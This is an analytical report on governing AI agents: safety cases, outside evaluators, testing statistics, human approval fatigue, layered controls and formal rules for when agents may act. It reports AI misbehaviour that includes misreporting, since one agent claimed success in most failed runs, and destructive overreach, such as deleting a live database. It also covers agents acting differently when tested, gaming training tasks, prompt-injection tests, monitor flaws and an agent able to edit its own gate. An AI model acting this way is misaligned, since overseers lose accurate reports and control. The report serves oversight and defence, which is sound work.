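### A written argument before further training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

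A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agent will not harm any outside system. The developer could support it as follows:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The environment has no route to the internet | Configuration checks, and attempts by capable agents to escape |
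| If a route exists, monitoring detects an attempt to use it | The share of deliberate test attempts that the monitors caught |
| After an alarm, the run stops before serious harm occurs | Timed shutdown drills |

Writing the claims down shows what the developer is assuming. Anthropic's tests depended on the first claim, and if someone had been required to supply evidence for it, they might have checked the connection. Even an honest safety case can be wrong. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in September, so a developer writing a safety case in August could have cited every available test and still reached a false conclusion.

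The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. A live monitor would automatically pause a run before it caused harm. Because agents may behave differently in tests, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would have to stop the run if that rate reached a set level.

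The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to employees' use of the long-running model or to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has since narrowed that gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI still calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

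### Who should judge the return

A safety case is less convincing when the company that wrote it also approves it. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee is somewhat independent of the executives, but this arrangement would not meet the card industry's rule on independent assessors.

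The developers have strong reasons to end a pause early. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Both companies were also preparing for expected stock-market listings, and a delayed model could hurt them.

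Those costs make a developer's decision to withdraw access fairly credible, because the developer is acting against its immediate commercial interest. A decision to restore access deserves more scrutiny, since the developer already wants to restore it. The developer should keep the power to stop an agent, because it knows its systems best and can act within minutes. An outside check would be most useful before the developer restores access.

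Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators access similar to employees'.

METR and Redwood had already tried such an arrangement in the review that found the monitoring weaknesses. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises.

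Two people found several new flaws in three weeks, which is a good argument for the arrangement. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, so the public learned much less than the company did. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect future reviews to be more transparent.

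AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. This is a fair reason to withhold code and technical details, but not a statement of whether the evaluators have checked a repair and think it works. OpenAI resumed training without such a statement. Anthropic likewise restarted its outside cyber tests while METR's independent review was still only planned.

Giving evaluators employee-like access would not by itself change the order of events, because most employees cannot stop a model's return either. A developer could require its evaluators to agree before it restores access, at least when the original failure reached outside systems. August AI similarly needs regulators' approval in Utah. This requirement would cause delays, and evaluators who depend on the company for access might hesitate to refuse.

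By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common safety standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the test at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. It says it paused its own training without knowing whether other developers followed comparable rules.

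The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. It would also set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. Perplexity is further limited as a guide to decisions about agents because it does not measure what a model can access. A model would have the same score in an offline sandbox as it would with a company's passwords.

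## How organisations judge whether controls are enough

OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged their own agents even though they had built the models and designed many of the tests. A company that buys an agent usually knows less about it. It has to use test results, records of what its reviewers approved, and the opinions of outsiders such as auditors and insurers to decide whether its controls are enough. Each of these can support a narrow claim about an agent, but none can show that it is safe in general.

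### What tests can show

One failure in testing proves that the agent can fail in that way, but a series of tests without failures proves much less. The rule of three can use such a series to set an upper limit on the failure rate only if the trials are independent, the test cases are representative and the system stays the same. All three conditions are hard to meet with agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of prompt-injection attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its automatic safety checks switched on. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios ten times each against recent Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate depends on whether the attempts were independent. If they were, it would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario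 largely repeat the same attack, and counting each scenario once gives 3/72, or about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, so an attacker who tuned them on the current one might do better.

The choice of test cases can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, agents stopped when the user's request mentioned the harm and the page confirmed it, but they often carried on when the evidence appeared only on the screen. In one set of runs, the agents always opened the page with the decisive fact, yet they took the harmful action in 39% or 63% of runs, depending on the configuration. When the fact was in a separate email off the agents' path, they hardly ever opened it and took the harmful action in more than 90% of runs. A company could therefore test its accounts agent with openly fraudulent requests, see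 it refuse them all, and learn little about whether it would heed a warning in a supplier's file.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call reliable validation "nearly impossible" because test results can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario, and only partly reflect real conditions. They still recommend using the results to find where agents fail, but advise organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until testing methods mature.

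The assumption that the system stays the same may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a company wants to show that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, which requires 3,000 trials without a failure. At 100 trials a day, that takes 30 days. If the supplier replaces the model every four weeks, the company has to start again before it finishes. An outside tool server can also add a function without the company's approval. Even if the agent never changes, attackers develop new kinds of attack that make last month's test cases out of date.

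A structural limit is easier to test than a model's judgement. A tester can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a supplier's record. If the permission system refuses, it should also refuse the agent, whatever the model's reasoning. IMDA recommends this kind of check for OpenClaw, with organisations attempting forbidden actions before they deploy the agent. But the check covers only the routes the tester tries. A tester at PocketOS who used the agent's own credentials would have missed the token in an unrelated file.

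An exclusion also becomes less certain when a model decides which actions it covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a system in which a language model labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A user can then write a rule such as "never delete" without knowing the tools' names. In simulations of such rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11%. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

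### Certifying a failure rate

Regulators require risk to be acceptable but don't say how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must not exceed it. A statistical tool would then check whether the system stays within that limit, without examining the model's internal workings.

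Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency-braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians:

1. The tool takes one image that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, for example with added glare or scratches on the lens. The alterations stay within ε.
2. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in its highest-ranked wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and transforms them if they do not.
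4. From the curve, it calculates the chance that a random alteration would push a wrong answer past a set level of confidence.
5. It repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step lets the tool estimate the rate of failures rarer than any it has observed, which the rule of three cannot do. But this step also makes the method depend heavily on scores following a bell curve. If extreme scores are slightly more common than the curve implies, the true failure rate could be many times the estimate. Researchers could check the method on networks of 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, where its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers.

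The guarantee is that, at a chosen level of confidence, the failure rate within ε is no higher than δ. The margin in the fifth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any set of scores between 0 and 1. For a margin *t* and a probability α of being wrong, the number of images required is

*n* = ln(1/α) / (2*t*²)

A margin of 1% at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 images, compared with 300 trials without a failure under the rule of three. Halving the margin quadruples the number of images. Levy and Perl use aviation's standard for critical functions, one failure in a billion operating hours, and observe that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10^18 images. A tool that processed a million images a second would need roughly 73,000 years. Their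 braking example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real car.

The method fits agents poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to the text that language models read, the models' confidence scores often failed a test for whether they followed a bell curve. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still close to the truth, but they have no formal guarantee without the bell curve. The method also deliberately excludes attackers and does not cover conditions outside ε. Unlike a braking camera, an agent changes what it sees next with each action. It is also hard to say what would count as a small alteration to a 50-step task, or which single wrong answer the tool should measure.

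The first stage of the proposal is useful even where the second does not work. Levy and Perl insist that the developer must not choose δ and that it must be published before testing begins. A company's risk committee could likewise set the figure before the team that built the agent runs any tests, so the team cannot look at the results and then decide they are good enough. Any certificate would also lapse when the system changes materially.

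### What reviewers let through

When tests cannot show whether controls are enough, organisations usually add an approval gate. Its value depends on how closely reviewers pay attention, which declines through automation bias as the agent builds a good record and through approval fatigue as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Either problem can occur without the other, since a reviewer who gets one request a week can still suffer from automation bias, and one who distrusts the agent can still be worn down by 200 requests a day. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on how far they trusted it and how tired or busy they were.

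Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To find out whether people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

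The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue, and even the early figure is too low for an approval step that protects anything important.

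Yan found that people reviewed more carefully in a different setting. In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They averaged 142 seconds on the 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. The session was short and the requests were in plain language, which may explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers. Some of the unrequested actions were mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

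Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant later asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions beyond the task that they covered. Overall, the share of such actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people asked to approve each action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment. But it suggests that "ask first" often postpones a decision until someone has less time to think about it, so an organisation that already knows it would refuse an action should exclude it.

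Reviewers may not realise when they miss problems. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded where participants looked and what they clicked, and warn that an active reviewer is not necessarily evaluating the work.

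Users may be unable to review an agent's requests for approval carefully because there are too many or because the requests leave out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to approve its own actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request left out information users needed. For example, a request to run a setup script gives the script's name but not the commands inside it, which could do anything. The reports are not a random sample of agents' work, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such damage is. But automatic approval is popular. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

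Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment. The recommendation makes more sense if reviewers pay closer attention to a few important decisions than to a stream of small ones. Consistent with this, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, although plans may simply need changing more often. An organisation that wants to rely on human review should therefore send reviewers few requests and measure what they catch.

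### Reading the override rate

IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that people reject or modify, and how long reviewers take to respond, since a quick response may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Both figures are easy to collect because the approval system already records them.

A low override rate can mean either that the agent's requests are sound or that the reviewer isn't checking them carefully.

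| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 10 | 100 |
| Bad requests rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 90 |

The override rate is the same, even though the second reviewer misses 90% of the bad requests. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent has become worse or that the reviewer has become more careful.

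Response times give some indication of whether reviewers are checking properly. Nobody can properly check a complicated contract in two seconds, but an expert may need only two seconds for a familiar request, and a ten-minute delay may mean that the reviewer was away. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who ran irrelevant checks would also have had long response times. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', which can reveal one careless reviewer but not a whole team that has become careless.

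A company can resolve the ambiguity by planting bad requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, because it then knows how many the reviewer should have rejected. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. If the reviewer misses 30, the gate stops only about half of such errors, whatever the override rate. The planted requests must resemble the errors that matter, including hidden ones, and be harmless if approved. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

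### Two controls and one forged letter

If an automatic checker and a clerk each miss 1% of bad changes to suppliers' bank details, only 0.01% get past both, provided that their failures are independent. In general, the share that gets past both is the share the checker misses multiplied by the share of those that the clerk also misses, and this second share can be far higher than 1%.

Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts agent a letter that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent proposes the change. The checker confirms that the proposed account number matches the letter. The clerk opens the letter, sees the right logo and the same account number, and approves the change. This is a common-cause failure because both checks rely on the letter and neither establishes whether the supplier sent it.

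Now suppose the company receives 10,000 bad changes over several years, and 90 of them come with a forged letter good enough to fool both the checker and the clerk. Among the other 9,910, each misses about ten, independently of the other. Each control therefore misses about 100 changes, which is the 1% that the company measured. But both miss the same 90, so the joint failure rate is 0.9%, ninety times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two rates. Adding the clerk reduced the number of missed changes only from 100 to 90. A fraudster who discovers which letters work will send more of them, which would raise the joint failure rate above 0.9%.

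The company would gain more from a control that uses different information. An employee could phone the supplier on a number the company held before the letter arrived. If the employee uses the number printed on the letter, the fraudster answers, and the third control fails with the other two.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of whether real reviewers miss commands independently of a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier caught (15%). If the misses were independent, about 100 commands would have passed both, but 110 did. The difference is small because people missed most commands anyway. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only from the classifier's 11.0% to 10.4%. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there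 were only a few, one difficult command could account for much of the pattern.

Controls that rely on the agent's own account of its work are especially likely to fail when the agent does. *CURA* (2026) examined an agent that fully completed about four in five desktop tasks. In 64 of its 71 failed runs, the agent claimed success at the end, and it never declared failure. If a reviewer and a second agent both check only the agent's summary, both will probably pass the failed work. *CURA* instead monitors the agent's behaviour as it works. The monitor typically gave a warning 31 steps ahead, early enough to stop the agent or call a person.

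The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. Even good monitors may catch less in use than in tests if capable models learn to evade them. Layering controls is still worthwhile, but a company should count two controls as separate only if it can name a plausible error that would defeat one but not the other.

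### GovTech's scores for residual risk

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, a method for deciding which risks need controls. It comes from GovTech, the Singapore agency that widened access to its coding agents in phases. An organisation lists what its agent can do, such as running code or making payments, and looks up the associated risks in a register. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below thresholds it has chosen. For the rest, it applies the recommended controls, some of which cannot be waived. It then evaluates the remaining risk and adds measures if that is unacceptable.

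One worked example lists 38 possible risks for a hypothetical research agent. After the company applies its thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten risks remain, with a total of 17 controls. One is prompt injection through a malicious website, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Filtering the risks this way makes a long list manageable, and developers without security training can follow the steps.

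The thresholds can also hide the worst risks. If a risk has to reach both thresholds, as the example implies, a catastrophic risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood is left off the list. Keeping every risk that scores 5 for impact would fix this but make the list longer.

The scores rest on assumptions that may be wrong. In a second example, a hypothetical agent builds web apps for people who cannot code. The risk that it deletes a database scores only 3 for impact, because the agent works in a staging environment and never touches the live app. PocketOS's agent was also working in staging when it deleted the live database. The same risk scores 4 for likelihood because Replit's agent had failed this way, but Khoo and colleagues describe such failures as relatively rare, and another assessor might reasonably have chosen 2.

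Khoo and colleagues accept that residual risk is hard to identify. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* names several sources of it, including safeguards that recognise only past attacks, combinations of capabilities, and employees who are deceived. It also allows the register to include a risk for which nobody knows an effective control, and the development team must then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Recording such a risk is better than leaving it out. But the development team usually wants to launch, so the decision should go instead to the central governance team, which already checks what developers declare under the framework.

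### Outside assessors

An assessor with no stake in the launch can correct for the developer's optimism. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard document for agents at banks and other financial firms. It would contain a testable claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated classes of action and under stated controls.

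The evidence for a firm's claim about its agent can reach three levels: the firm's own records, the firm's tests of the agent in the environment where it will work, and the same tests run by a qualified independent assessor. Under a non-compensatory rule, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance. The claim about autonomy also fails if the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, so a firm could not call an agent supervised merely because someone clicks a button.

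Independent testing makes it harder for a firm to report only favourable results. But an assessor who only repeats existing tests will miss anything those tests leave out, so assessors should be free to add their own. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system for themselves and found weaknesses that repeating OpenAI's own checks might not have revealed.

Hsu and colleagues also address faults with a common cause, which agent-by-agent audits would miss. Large banks increasingly build many agents on one internal platform. If the platform's standard credential grants too much access, every agent has the same fault, and none of their individual profiles would show it. They therefore propose giving the platform its own profile. If the claim in that profile failed, the profiles of all the agents that depend on the platform would lapse. The proposal is untested, and a profile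 would show only how an agent performed in one configuration, so a new model or broader credentials could void it.

### What a refusal to insure shows

An insurer's view carries weight because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. Since 2025, some insurers have moved to exclude AI-related losses from general business policies, while others have begun to sell cover written for AI systems. However, a company cannot conclude from a refusal that its agent is too dangerous, or from a policy that the agent is safe.

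Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million through an agent's error. The expected cost is £10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect around ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20, so it can set a premium. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and one flaw would affect them all. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing £1 billion. An insurer might sensibly refuse that business even though each company's own risk is unchanged.

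An insurer may also refuse cover because it lacks past claims to set prices from, or because it is unsure who would be legally responsible. A blanket exclusion applies equally to an agent that drafts emails and one that moves money, so it is no evidence of how risky either one is. A specific refusal is more informative. If an insurer will cover an accounts agent only when a structural limit caps its daily payments, it has probably identified the part of the risk that it cannot bound.

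An insurance policy is also limited evidence that controls are enough, because the insurer's loss is capped at a stated amount. The harm may exceed that amount, and some of it may fall on people the policy does not compensate. A patient could not tell from Doctronic's malpractice insurance, for instance, whether an automated renewal was safe.

Whatever the reason for a refusal, the company must bear the loss itself. The person who accepts the risk needs to know that, and should compare the largest plausible loss with what the company could pay.

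### What a risk acceptance should record

A written risk acceptance lets people challenge the decision and keeps it from outlasting the evidence behind it. Here is how a company might complete one for an agent that pays invoices but cannot change bank details.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The finance director, who can suspend the agent at any time |
| Scope | Payments to existing suppliers, using the named model version, tools and credentials |
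| Evidence | 300 varied test invoices with no wrong payment; failed attempts to exceed the limits using the agent's credentials; 60 planted errors, all caught by the clerk |
| Limit | £2,000 per payment and £10,000 per day, enforced by the bank |
| Insurance | None for errors by AI agents, so the company bears any loss |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Triggers for earlier review | A new model or tool; wider credentials; a payment to the wrong account; a planted error that the clerk misses; a new kind of invoice fraud |

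The owner should be a named person with authority over the money or the system at risk. A committee can advise, but if no one person is responsible, everyone may assume someone else is watching.

The evidence entry should include the assumptions and any unfavourable results. It should also describe what was tested, because "tested successfully" is useless to a later reader. A reader who sees "300 invoices from 80 suppliers, none of them forged" can tell that the company has no evidence about forged invoices.

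The limit entry should give the largest loss that could occur before somebody noticed. If an employee checks the bank statement every working morning, an error on Tuesday can cost at most £10,000. If the agent also pays at weekends, errors from Friday to Sunday can cost £30,000 before Monday's check, and that is the loss the owner is accepting. For a change to bank details, nobody could complete this entry without first restricting the later payments. A blank entry would show that the owner was about to accept an unknown loss.

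The triggers matter because the agent can change long before the expiry date. The company should connect them to events it can detect automatically, such as a change in the model's version number, so that the review does not depend on someone remembering that the acceptance exists. It should also enforce the expiry date automatically, by issuing the agent a payment credential that stops working on that day unless the owner renews the acceptance.

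## A decision rule drawn from the cases

A company can complete a risk acceptance only after deciding whether the agent may take the action at all. The organisations in the earlier cases made that decision for different reasons, and few stated what would lead them to change it.

| Action class | Ground for concern | Remedy | What was bounded | Condition for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases, security and permission changes (Dayos) | Severe harm that is hard to undo | Exclusion | Neither size nor probability of harm | Better safeguards, proven in real use; no figure |
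| Banking transactions (OpenAI's Operator) | Costly errors or attacks that are hard to reverse | Trained refusal | Neither | None published |
| Opening financial sites (Claude in Chrome) | Hidden instructions | Site block, later a permission prompt | Neither | None published |
| Deleting a storage volume (Railway) | Permanent loss of data | 48-hour hold | Records lost, if the customer notices in time | None stated |
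| Renewing listed medicines (Utah) | Harm to patients | Doctors' review, reduced in stages | Error rate, at about 1.2% if 250 reviews find no serious error | 250 patients, then 1,000 more, plus "consistent safety" that the state has not defined |
| Renewing controlled substances (Utah) | Abuse by patients | Exclusion | Neither | None stated |
| Dismissing an employee (California) | Errors, and the belief that a person should decide | Corroboration by a person | Neither | A change in the law |
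| Training with live internet access (OpenAI) | Agents reaching outside systems | Exclusion | Neither | Progress in alignment, monitoring and internet security; no figure |
| Paying salaries (Terminal 3) | Wrong or malicious payments | Ceiling on each payroll run | Total paid per run | A new ceiling each month |

Only Terminal 3 and Railway limited how much damage a failure could do. Only Utah counted cases in a way that could put an upper limit on the probability of failure. In the other six rows, nobody stated an upper limit on either the damage or the probability, and the remedies range from full exclusion to a prompt that the user can click through.

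The reason for restricting an action affects what could justify changing the restriction. Better evidence of safety could justify reconsidering Dayos's exclusion, but not California's rule, which makes no exception for accurate systems. If an organisation worries about errors but doesn't say what evidence would settle the worry, it may keep or loosen the restriction without a clear standard. Dayos could keep its exclusion indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened early limits on payments and financial sites.

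### The rule

The following rule is this report's synthesis of the cases. None of the organisations states it in this form, and nobody has tested it.

1. Define the action class by its effect.
2. Ask whether the agent needs the action to do its job. If not, exclude it.
3. Look for an impact cap. If a structural limit keeps the largest possible loss within what the owner of the risk will tolerate, allow the action under that cap.
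4. If no tolerable cap exists, look for a limit on the probability of failure, using tests and controls that fail independently. If that limit meets a tolerance set beforehand, allow the action under those controls.
5. If the company can defend neither limit, exclude the action.
6. Write down what would reopen the question.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to a single condition. Let *L* be the largest loss possible in a period and *T* the loss the owner will tolerate. Let *N* be the number of actions in the period, *p* the upper limit on the failure rate and *K* the highest expected number of failures the owner will accept. The company allows the action only if the agent needs it and

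*L* ≤ *T* or *N* × *p* ≤ *K*

The condition does not include the money the agent would save, so a large saving cannot make up for a missing limit. The owner has to set *K* very low where one failure could be ruinous, because *N* × *p* accounts for how often failures happen, not how much harm each one does. The rule applies only where the law leaves the choice to the company.

Step 1 matters because two actions can look alike in software but cause very different harm. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. They count internal writes, such as updates to customer records, as reversible and movements of funds as irreversible. A change to a supplier's bank details is technically an internal write, but it redirects money. A company that classified it as an internal write would treat it as reversible, like a case note.

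Step 2 often removes a risk with little loss of benefit. IMDA describes agents at Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, that read customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. The bank wanted more consistent analysis and less manual work. It could get both without letting the agents accept or reject customers, so they only extract, draft and check, and employees make the decisions.

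Step 3 comes before step 4 because a cap requires no estimate of how often the agent fails, and it still holds when the supplier replaces the model.

The exclusion in step 5 needs a structural limit, and even that may have gaps. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), a preprint from the company Pheo, presents a gate that sorts an agent's commands into 33 classes. An agent with a good record can be allowed to act alone in 20 of them, but never in the other 13. Taneja and Weber gave an agent 53 downloadable sets of instructions that each included an action from those 13 classes, even though a public registry had cleared them. The agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped it every time. If the 23 cases were independent, that result would still be consistent with a gate that misses about 12% of such attempts. The gate also runs on the same machine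 as the agent, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with command-line access could edit the settings that switch the gate on.

### Vetoes, thresholds and budgets

Three preprints from 2026 propose formulas for deciding when an agent may act. One blocks the action if any condition fails, one requires more confidence as the stakes rise, and one counts each action against a budget.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, sets out a non-compensatory rule called "Right-to-Act". A company lists its required conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, and an action *a* scores 1 on each condition it meets and 0 on each it fails:

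allow *a* only if *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every *i*

Otherwise the system defers the action, passes it to a person or requests more information. Lavi contrasts this with a score that adds up weighted signals and allows the action once the total reaches a threshold θ:

*w*₁*x*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ(*a*) ≥ θ

In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI system proposes to disable a user's account. Automated flags, similarity to known abuse, the model's confidence and the account's history all favour disabling it, but nobody has checked whether the user's device was compromised. Suppose the platform scores each of these four factors and the device check from 0 to 1, weights each score at 0.2, and disables the account if the total reaches 0.75. Full scores on the four factors give a weighted total of 0.8, so the platform disables the account without the check. Under Right-to-Act, the missing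 check would block the action.

Lavi proves that the two systems can disagree and concludes that adjusting the weights cannot fix the score. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without the failed one. With a threshold of 0.85, they could not, so a missing check would always save the account. Lavi would call this a hard constraint in disguise, which seems fair, but it means that a company can get a veto without abandoning scoring.

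The proposal has no test results, and its main weakness is that Lavi doesn't specify how to choose the conditions. A company could require "sufficient evidence" before its agent changes bank details, but someone would still have to decide whether 600 clean trials are sufficient.

In Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, the required confidence rises with the severity of the action. They name four conditions: the agent has understood the request, relies on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and has the authority to act. If *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises, then

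allow *a* only if P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

In the proposal's example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise it must ask. A company might require 90% confidence that the conditions hold before the agent holds a seat, which it can release, and 99.9% before it cancels a ticket. When it is certain whether each condition holds, the proposal works like Lavi's, because every condition must hold.

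The proposal suits cases where uncertainty is modest and measurable. It is much weaker where nobody can estimate the probability, since an overconfident agent would pass a 99.9% threshold as easily as a 90% one. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates may be poorly calibrated or gamed. They also report no experiments and describe their claims as hypotheses. The threshold rules out no action entirely unless the company sets it unreachably high for the most severe ones. Even perfect confidence would show only that the company's policy permits the action, which could still cause harm.

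Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance. The system compares each proposed action with a safe default, such as recording a deletion request without carrying it out. It then estimates how much more the action could lose than the default, adds a safety margin, and calls the total the action's reserve. If *c*ₜ is the reserve for action *t* and *B* is the starting budget, then

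allow action *t* only if *c*ₜ ≤ *B* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum in brackets covers the reserves of the actions it has already allowed. The budget falls by the whole reserve even if nothing goes wrong. In return, the company gets a guarantee about the total. If each reserve is large enough with a stated probability, and the chances of the reserves being too small add up to no more than 5%, then total losses stay within total reserves with at least 95% probability. Over 20 actions, for example, each reserve would need to be large enough 99.75% of the time.

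Chen tested the system on 360 recorded runs in which three models worked on a database. The agents took no destructive actions with budgets of up to 6,250 units, but took them in 53.3% of runs with a budget of 6,500, and the average loss rose from about $227 to $947. This happened because deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so whoever set the budget was also deciding whether agents could delete tables.

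A simulation of customer refunds produced a more gradual trade-off. A fixed limit on each action released about 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by the actions' consequences, with an average loss of $287. A budget of 700 units released 77% with a loss of $147, and a budget of 1,000 released all of it with a loss of about $302. The loss included legitimate requests that the system refused, so blocking everything would also have produced a loss. But the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses.

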